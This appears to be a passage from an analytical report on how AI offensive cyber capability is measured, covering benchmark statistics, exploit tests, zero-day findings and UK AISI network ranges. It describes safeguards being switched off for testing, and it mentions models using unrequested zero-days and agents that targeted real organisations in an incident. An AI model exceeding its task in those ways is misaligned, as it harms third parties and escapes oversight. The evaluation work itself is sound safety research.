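| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts, five at each of 21 tasks. If that is the right total, GPT-5.5 had three more successful attempts than Mythos Preview. The standard error of each score would be between 4 and 10 percentage points, depending on how often the five attempts at a task succeed or fail together. The Decoder notes that the gap between the top two models is within the margin of error, and UK AISI had earlier reported an expert score of 73% for Mythos Preview, which would have placed it first. The evidence that both models outperform GPT-5.4 is stronger, since each had at least 17 more successful attempts.

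UK AISI has turned to larger tests for newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports the two models' performance on a cyber range. Evaluators are unlikely to learn much from 21 puzzles about a model that solves a whole network in every completed run.

### How to read a time horizon

Success rates on different test sets are hard to compare, because scoring 70% on one set may be easier than scoring 40% on another. Time horizons are meant to solve this by placing all tasks on one scale, the time a human expert would need to complete them. METR developed the method for software engineering, drawing on item response theory, which exam designers use to relate a candidate's ability to a question's difficulty.

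Testers run a model on tasks of many lengths and fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(log₂ *H*₅₀ − log₂ *t*)))

*H*₅₀ is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm makes each doubling of length an equal step, so going from five minutes to ten counts as much as going from five hours to ten. This suits task sets that range from seconds to a full day.

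The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Setting *P* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

*H*₈₀ = *H*₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/*a*)

where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, the odds of success at 80%. Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an *a* of 0.69. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and its chance on an eight-hour task is 20%. So one model can have a horizon of two hours or of half an hour, depending on how much reliability the reader wants, and a horizon quoted without its success rate means little.

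UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. This estimate assumes 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks that resemble those in the institute's suite.

The 16 minutes are human time, not how long the agent can work unattended. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes the same point about METR's horizons. Machines and people can take very different amounts of time on the same task. In the original Cybench paper, each of the eight models spent less than eight hours in total on guided attempts at all 40 tasks, including the one that took the fastest human team 25 hours, though the models failed at much of the work.

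The curve does not show what happens during a task. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of human-equivalent work, its success rate would halve with each additional *H*₅₀ of task length. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's data fitted this pattern. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than that on long tasks, and Ord concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

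*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results from tasks of different lengths cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent never fails at one kind of task and fails at a steady rate at another. Both kinds contribute successes among short tasks, but nearly all the successes among long tasks are of the first kind. The combined curve of success rate against task length therefore flattens out, even though the agent's risk of failure never falls during any task. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish this effect of mixing tasks from a real fall in risk. The difference matters for intrusions because a defender would like to know whether an agent that has survived its first hour in a network is likely to fail in the second, which cannot be determined from a time horizon.

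### How fast horizons are growing

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, using models released since late 2024. If *d* is the doubling time in months, a horizon of *H*₀ grows after *m* months to

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, task length would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would be a little over two hours at the slower rate and a little over nine at the faster one. The revision to the growth rate therefore raises the two-year projection from part of an expert's working day to more than a full one.

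Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends. UK AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth, and its tasks were poorly suited to settling the question. Only six take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time when UK AISI removed the token limit. Without failures to show where success drops off, a logistic curve with a horizon of 15 hours fits the data about as well as one with a horizon of 150.

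UK AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. But the limit probably understates the newest models' abilities most, because they gain more from a larger budget. It may therefore make growth in time horizons look slower than it is.

The time a task takes people is also only loosely related to its difficulty for a model, as UK AISI acknowledges. GPT-5.5 succeeded in almost every attempt at the longest tasks, yet failed more than a quarter of its attempts at the expert tier with a budget twenty times as large. If the horizon estimates include the expert tasks, many of its failures must have been on puzzles that people finish in less than eight hours. A trend in time horizons is therefore a trend in an average over tasks that are unexpectedly easy for models and others that are unexpectedly hard.

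The study by Peters is a useful comparison because it used different tasks and almost no money. It covered five test sets, with tasks that take people from half a second to 25 hours, and models going back to 2019. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months. METR's horizon for software tasks was about ten times as long. Peters gave each model only one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, and estimated most of the human times with AI assistance. A reader pointed out that first-solve times reflect the fastest teams, and Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap with METR.

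Peters later set up Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, according to the grant report *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Lyptus repeated the study with ten security professionals, who helped calibrate the time estimates for 291 tasks. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019, or every 5.7 months for those since 2024, and was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

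| Estimate | Success rate | Horizon of a recent model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | 5 months |
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | – | 8 months |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | 50% | 3.1 to 3.2 hours | 5.7 months |

The horizon in the Lyptus study is about 31 times as long as the one Peters found with models released some ten months earlier. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, ten months of progress should have multiplied it by about 3.4. The newest models were above the trend, but most of the remaining ninefold difference presumably comes from better time estimates, different tasks and larger budgets. Plotting the two horizons on one graph would therefore give a misleading doubling time of two months for hacking ability.

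A larger token budget alone can greatly increase a model's time horizon. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million. At the study's rate of growth, an increase that large would take about ten months.

Doubling times are more reliable than horizons. If a tester underestimates every human time by a factor of three, every model's horizon will be too short by the same factor, but the growth rate won't change. This is probably why recent estimates of the doubling time agree fairly well while the horizons do not. When UK AISI recalculated its February result leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Its estimate from METR's data on software tasks is similar, at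 4.2 months. The choice of starting date matters more, as the two Lyptus figures show. A doubling time of four to six months seems well supported for 2024 to early 2026, but the same evidence provides little information about late 2026, because the longest tasks were already too short to measure the best models.

### The parts of an intrusion that puzzles leave out

A capture-the-flag score is evidence about one or two of the *p* values in the formula that multiplies the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. It is most informative about finding and exploiting a technical weakness. Someone designed each puzzle to be solved, so persistence helps, and the agent does not have to choose a target or decide whether to keep working on one machine or switch to another that might be easier.

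A longer puzzle is not necessarily more like a real intrusion. A person may spend 12 hours on a puzzle because it requires difficult mathematics or a slow reading of one program. Twelve hours inside a company network might consist of a hundred simple actions, where the hard part is remembering what was found on each machine and noticing when a plan has failed. Irregular found in late 2025 that models were good at the individual actions and much worse at planning, keeping track of a network and recovering from dead ends. Results on cyber ranges have improved greatly since then, but no one could have inferred that progress from the puzzle results.

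The puzzles also have no penalty for mistakes that would alert defenders and no staff to deceive, and few require the agent to use a stolen credential on a second machine. The task ends when the agent gets the flag, whereas a criminal would still have to find the valuable data, copy or encrypt it, and get paid.

Peters recognised that the original study was narrow, because all of its longer tasks were competition puzzles. For the follow-up, Lyptus added CVE-Bench and CyberGym, two task sets built from flaws found in real software.

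## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Several tests, including CVE-Bench and CyberGym, use real programs instead of invented puzzles. Unlike a typical puzzle, a real program can have millions of lines of code, nearly all of them harmless, and often has protections that its developers have improved for decades.

Real software makes it easier to measure three abilities separately. Reproducing a known flaw means writing an input that makes a program fail as a report describes. Building an exploit means turning that failure into something useful to an attacker, such as running commands or reading a protected file. Finding an unknown flaw means locating it without any report. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes an early study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of published flaws when given descriptions of them, but only 7% without.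 A score on real software therefore means little unless the reader knows what information the agent had.

### Reproducing a known flaw

CyberGym contains 1,507 old flaws that developers have since fixed. The agent receives a description of one flaw and the program's code, in which the faulty part isn't marked. It succeeds if its input crashes the flawed version of the program but not the fixed version. This comparison is a simple, automatic check that the agent triggered the right flaw.

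Scores on CyberGym have risen quickly. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) listed 28.9% as the best result in February. By June, Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4.6 at 74% and suspected that the test was essentially saturated. The instructions do not make clear that a model must use only the flaw described, and leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts. The security company TrendAI has since reported 97%, more than 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, with a system built mainly on the older Opus 4.6. The scaffold may explain much of the improvement, but TrendAI also gave the system records from its own research on more than 180 software projects. If some of those records cover CyberGym's flaws, the system was partly looking up answers.

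Even a perfect score would not show that a model can carry out an attack, because many crashes only stop a program, and an attacker usually wants to control it.

### Building an exploit

CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known flaws, and an agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight harmful results, such as reading files or gaining privileges. The best score in Zhuo and colleagues' table was 12.5%, which is now out of date. OpenAI uses 34 of the applications and withholds both the source code and the description of the flaw, so its scores also partly measure the ability to find flaws. BountyBench, the set of flaws from reward programmes that SaferAI used in its loss estimates, is also small and has separate tasks for finding, exploiting and fixing a flaw.

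*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The AI agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, the agent has to run code that it should not be allowed to run and use that code to retrieve a flag. A second AI agent then reads the log to check that the first one used the intended flaw.

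With a two-hour limit and standard protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on:

| Model | Successes, protections off | Successes when repeated, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

None of the other four models succeeded with the protections on. Some of the drop may be chance, because a model can fail a task it solved earlier, but the drop is too large to be mostly chance. The right-hand column is closer to what an attacker would face, because software makers normally ship their products with these protections on.

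Requiring models to use the intended flaw may overstate the practical gap between the top two. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags by any route and GPT-5.5 captured 210, a difference of 8%, compared with 31% when only the intended flaw counts. In many of the extra captures, the agent found a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues exclude these captures to compare models on the same problem, which is sensible for a benchmark, but an attacker could use either flaw. Some of the extra flags may also come from flaws in old software that the models remembered from training.

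GPT-5.5 used about $23 of computing on an average successful task, but an attacker would also pay for failed attempts, not knowing in advance which tasks would succeed. Averaged over all 898 tasks, the cost was $34.55 per task, which comes to about $259 for each working exploit. The developers' safety filters were off in all these runs. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it used a single tool in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the others.

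Later models have done better. OpenAI reported scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI they estimated that only 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. If OpenAI used the same scoring, Astra has solved about two-thirds of the solvable tasks.

ExploitBench covers fewer flaws in more detail. It tests agents on 41 flaws in V8, all since fixed, using 16 automatic checks that run from triggering the flaw to taking full control of the V8 process (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). The agent receives the flawed version and the code that fixes it, and V8's own protections stay on. In May 2026, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so in any case with the standard scaffold.

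Less than four months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen solutions in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol 11.5%. The 61-point drop is a good reason to distrust the perfect score, although the newer flaws may be harder and the two scores may count repeated attempts differently. Astra still scored more than three times as high as Sol on the newer flaws, and during the test it used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.

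### Old flaws on 300 servers

In all these tests, the agent knows which program to attack. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, gave 19 models less information. Each agent received a server's network address, a few standard security tools and an instruction to take control of the server. The server ran one program with a known flaw, alongside one or three up-to-date programs with no known flaws. The agent had about 40 minutes or 40 steps.

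The team, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, built the servers from 30 flaws published between 2015 and 2025. Each flaw appears on ten servers with different combinations of other programs. A model got credit for a server if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Success rates ranged from 10.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, to 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with Claude Opus 4.5 close behind. The newest models in the test date from December 2025, so 69.3% is probably well below what the best models could do a year later.

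Adding more harmless programs alongside the flawed one barely lowered the average success rate, from about 39% with one harmless program to 36% with three. Working out which program to attack was evidently not the main difficulty, at least with so few to choose from. Luo and colleagues attribute the strongest models' failures mostly to the tools and how the models used them, rather than to poor reasoning.

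The test imitates an attack on a neglected server fairly well, but it has two important limits. First, one of the standard tools contains ready-made exploits for many published flaws. Gemini 3 Pro Preview exploited a flaw disclosed after its training data ended because it found the matching exploit in the toolkit. This is a realistic success, since a criminal can use the same toolkit, but writing an exploit is a different skill. Second, the 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws. Luo and colleagues' confidence intervals for individual models match the formula for 150 independent servers in each group. If a model tends to succeed or fail on all the servers that share a flaw, the real uncertainty is about twice as large.

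Every test server also had an exploitable flaw. If one in twenty servers on the internet had such a flaw, an agent with a 70% success rate on the test would break into 3.5% of the servers it tried.

### FrontierCyber: no planted flaw and no known path

Nobody can know in advance whether current, fully updated software can be broken into. Irregular accepts this uncertainty in FrontierCyber, a benchmark of off-the-shelf software and hardware that includes databases, browsers, routers and physical phones. The testers don't plant flaws or suggest where to look.

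Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains how it makes such an open-ended search repeatable. Each challenge specifies an environment (the real system, with its normal protections where possible), an objective (such as reading a phone's contacts or running code on a server) and a configuration (the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget). Two models therefore start from the same position and aim for the same result, but they can take different routes.

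Because there is no reference solution, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is. It considers factors such as how complex the system is, how closely people have already examined it, and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. It then sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite, and adjusts its estimates after seeing how models perform.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%. Its successes included several zero-days. One, in a widely used open-source database, let someone with a restricted account take over the database server. Irregular estimates that an experienced specialist would typically need several days to find and exploit it. Another affected several current phone models with the latest security updates and let a malicious app read or change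 other apps' files. Irregular says GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, so Sol's discoveries do not mark a new level of ability.

In a third case, the maker had written a fix but had not released it. The fix entered the program's public code 55 minutes before the run began. Sol found it, identified its purpose and produced a working exploit five hours after the fix appeared. Users could not install the fix until four days later.

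GPT-6 Astra did much better when Irregular tested it and Sol on a newer version of the benchmark with 226 challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Sol's two results, 19 of 197 and 34 of 226, do not show that Sol improved. The set of challenges changed, and a challenge can get easier as people publish flaws in the software it uses. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. The 86 successes also cannot be counted as 86 zero-days, because a challenge may be solvable with a flaw that is already public.

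The difficulty bands look unreliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. Irregular warns that its difficulty prediction for any single challenge may be wrong, but these results are averages over whole bands. The comparison between the two models does not depend on the bands, and it is the strongest public evidence that the ability to attack up-to-date software rose sharply in 2026.

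Astra's performance against the best-protected systems is less clear. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and in one of its browser challenges a major protection was off. But OpenAI reports that in sessions led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The companies may mean different things by "hardened", and an expert leading a session can steer a model away from dead ends.

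### Checking and reporting new flaws

An evaluator can't compare a new flaw with an answer key, so FrontierCyber relies on evidence from the target. In every challenge, Irregular hides a flag that an agent can obtain only by reaching the objective. It also leaves markers that reveal partial success, such as an app with a unique name installed on a phone. If an agent that is supposed to have only browser access mentions that name, it has probably obtained information that the browser should have kept from it. Experts then review the logs that need interpretation, with help from an AI grader that Irregular calibrates against their judgements. They also check how widely a flaw applies. For example, Irregular reproduced one of Astra's database flaws in several versions of the software, including the latest.

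The evaluator then reports the flaw privately to the maker and withholds the details until users have had a chance to install a fix. This protects users, but outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust when they most want to check it. Once the flaw is public, evaluators can no longer use it to test whether later models would discover it unaided.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

This problem was acute in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic described only a few. It limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Some security experts were sceptical. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the affair a marketing stunt,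 according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, but Epoch AI notes that several used an early version of Mythos Preview or nearly saturated tests.

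Anthropic's best-known figure is also about exploitation. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post from flyingpenguin, objects that the Firefox test in Anthropic's technical report used only the browser's JavaScript engine, without its outer protections, and that Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws. Both are good reasons not to describe the result as breaking into Firefox or finding new flaws. They weaken the comparison between the models much less, because it was about what each model could do with a flaw once it had one.

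The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might also have found many more flaws with that much spending.

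Epoch AI cites two findings that support this suspicion. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. And in curl, a very heavily checked open-source program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier AI tools. Neither finding is decisive, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already identified is easier than finding it in a large program, and curl may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, but that its advantage in discovery was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check what the models find. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires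 human intervention* (2026) also stresses how much depends on human direction and checking.

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US congressional subcommittee that there had been no sudden jump. An AI agent had found a flaw in a common database in 2024, the CyberGym researchers found 15 zero-days in spring 2025, and Google reported about 20 more that summer. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. This history is good evidence that AI-discovered zero-days were predictable, and it fits Epoch AI's caution about discovery. It does not address exploitation, where Epoch AI's case for a jump is strongest. Meserole's main numerical trend comes from a test of ordinary programming.

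To tell whether a newer model is better at finding flaws, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and the same code. Irregular's comparison of Astra and Sol comes close to this for OpenAI's models, and Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. No comparable public test separated the effect of Mythos Preview's skill from that of the money spent on running it.

### From a flaw to an intrusion

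Tests on real flaws are closer to real risk in one respect, because an exploit for current software would work outside the laboratory if an attacker could find somewhere to use it. Irregular lists several reasons why a newly found flaw may be useless. An organisation may not use the faulty part of the program, an attacker's input may never reach it, or the flaw may not lead to anything worth having. Even a successful exploit usually gives access to only one machine. Luo and colleagues note that their agents did not have to gain further privileges or move to other machines, and faced no decoys or active defenders. Like puzzles, these tests cover only one or two stages of an attack, and they do not measure the risk from the many intruders who log in with a stolen password.

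The results help estimate what an attack would cost. An attacker can use one exploit against every organisation that runs the flawed program until they install a fix. At ExploitGym's price of about $259 per exploit, an attacker with 1,000 targets would spend about 26 cents on each. That price is for known flaws with protections off, so an exploit for up-to-date software would cost more, but even $100,000 would be $100 per target. Zhuo and colleagues expect the biggest change in obscure and poorly maintained software, which used to be safe partly because it wasn't worth an expert's time.

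Flaws lead most directly to losses in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. An attacker who exploits one may be able to take the money at once, without moving through a network. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended. With eight simulated attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million at the prices of the day, $15 million more than the next best model.

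## Attacks on simulated company networks

Few targets yield money as directly as a smart contract. An intruder in a company network usually starts on a machine that holds little of value and has to reach one that holds more. Cyber ranges test whether an agent can do this alone. Until April 2026, no model had completed either of UK AISI's first two ranges. By December, two OpenAI models were completing a harder range in every run that wasn't interrupted by a technical fault.

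These are the best public results on long attacks. But UK AISI's three ranges are small networks, and nobody was watching them.

### How a range works

The builders of a range decide what the imaginary organisation does, which machines it needs and what an intruder would want to reach. They then set up virtual machines and restrict which ones can communicate. In *AgentCyberRange*, these restrictions prevent an agent from scanning the whole network from its starting point, so it has to take over some machines to see others. The builders also include services with no usable flaw, so the agent has to work out where to attack.

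UK AISI's first two ranges each contain a planted series of weaknesses that leads from the starting point to the target. The builders divide this route into steps, each with a result that testers can check. Software resets the machines between runs so that an agent can't use access opened in an earlier run. *AgentCyberRange* also uses a separate program to check each claimed success against evidence from the machines, since an agent's own report may be wrong.

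Testers record how many steps of the attack the agent completed and whether it reached the end. The step count is most useful while no model can finish.

The chance of finishing, which matters more to an attacker, is very sensitive to the agent's reliability at each step. If all steps are equally hard and the agent has to complete them in order, it needs a 96% chance of success at each step to finish a 32-step range in 30% of runs. At 98% it would finish about half its runs, and at 90% only 3%.

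Steps also differ in difficulty. An agent with an 84% chance of completing each step would finish a seven-step range in about 30% of runs. If models finish a longer range just as often, its steps are easier on average. Readers can use step counts to compare models on the same range, but not to compare the difficulty of different ranges.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The full attack on The Last Ones, the company network described earlier, takes 32 steps. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), UK AISI compared models released over 18 months and gave each 10 million tokens. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

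That paper estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack. UK AISI estimated 20 hours for the same 32 steps when it reported on Claude Mythos Preview in April. The later estimate is the better choice because it presumably replaced the earlier one. The difference matters little, since going from 14 hours to 20 is about half a doubling, or between two and three months of progress at the rate UK AISI measured on its puzzles.

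In April, with a limit of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first full solves by any model. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for 96 of its steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. That is only slightly above Opus 4.6's average, so most of Mythos Preview's advantage came from the runs it finished.

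UK AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's May results, this checkpoint solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The name had not changed, so anyone relying on the April report would have underestimated the model within weeks.

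GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, but sources disagree about how often it succeeded. An early report from gentic.news gives two solves in ten attempts, while UK AISI's own later account gives three. UK AISI does not explain the change, but its later figure is the better one to use. The discrepancy barely affects any conclusion about the model, because ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one.

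### What a larger budget buys

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. This is an example of inference scaling, in which a finished model does better when it can use more computing on a task. UK AISI found gains of up to 59% from the tenfold increase in tokens, which fits Opus 4.6's improvement after allowing for rounding.

With the same token budget, new models completed about eight more steps of the attack than models from 18 months earlier. Using ten times as many tokens added about six steps, which on this range matches the gain from a little over a year of model development.

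UK AISI expects that models would get further with more than 100 million tokens, and that recent models would gain the most. The evidence is more limited for runs with larger token budgets, because Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million.

Spending more is probably the easiest way for an attacker to improve their results, because it takes no extra skill. At the price per token of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on UK AISI's newest range, 100 million tokens would cost about $230, which is well within a criminal's means. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it cannot complete an attack therefore needs to show that it still fails at a budget a criminal could afford.

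More tokens are a poor substitute for a better model, though. If every further tenfold increase in tokens added another six steps for Opus 4.6, it would need almost 50 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, which would cost more than $100,000 at the same price per token. Mythos Preview sometimes completed all 32 steps within 100 million tokens.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy imitates the internal network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. The builders did not deliberately include a route for attackers to follow. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that the designers worked through how attackers might get in and tried to block them. Experts then reviewed the design.

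*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and NCSC helped review it. The range had separate sections for office work, management and research, a dedicated machine for administrators, and automated protection against malicious software. The agent started with a connection to the network but no credentials. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research section, and the testers gave it no further guidance.

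A planted route guarantees that a range can be solved, but an agent that solves it has found something people put there to be found. To succeed on Zero Energy, a model had to find a weakness that the builders and reviewers had missed, which is much closer to what a real intruder has to do. This realism makes failures harder to interpret, because until some model succeeded, nobody could know whether the network had a way through.

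Two of the three models that UK AISI tested found one:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. UK AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

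Headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, as in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took almost three times as long. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares passing a test with writing one, which doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

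UK AISI was most struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and called it "original and experimental security research".

The test also shows how easily an operator can run several attacks at once. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a period of at most 96 hours. The median and fastest times imply that the twelve runs took at least 124 hours in total, so some must have overlapped. A human team would need more people to attack more networks at once. In the formula for yearly losses, this affects *A*, the number of attempts per attacker, as well as the success rate.

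Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than it should have been. A configuration mistake let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. UK AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold but no credentials, so the result is much better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to get into one. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines, and the software lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards. UK AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, so the scores don't describe the released products.

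Other differences from a real company could have made the test either easier or harder than a real intrusion. Zero Energy had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, so the agents had less to search through but also fewer ways in. Many real networks contain forgotten machines, and one of those could be easier to attack than a new network that experts had just reviewed.

The agents might also have done better with a stronger scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering them, so UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". But for a model that solved every run, such improvements could only show up as shorter times and lower costs. Testers would learn little from a new model's perfect score on Zero Energy unless they also compared its speed.

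Internet access was off throughout, unlike in the July test described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, where agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

SpecterOps has a commercial interest in this kind of testing. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises ready-made ranges and quotes UK AISI's thanks for the company's work on the earlier ones. On 5 November, five days before UK AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. The partnership lets SpecterOps offer OpenAI's security models to its customers, and there is no sign that OpenAI saw the range in advance. Results for other companies' models would still be valuable, and UK AISI plans to produce them.

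### What a dozen runs can show

NCSC responded to Zero Energy by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, so it matters how much weight 12 runs can bear. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 12 solves out of 12, the lower end is the rate *p* at which twelve successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

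*p*¹² = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.74

For three solves out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true solve rate runs from about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true rate of 7% would get three or more solves only about 2.5% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as often.

| Range | Model | Solves | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
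| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

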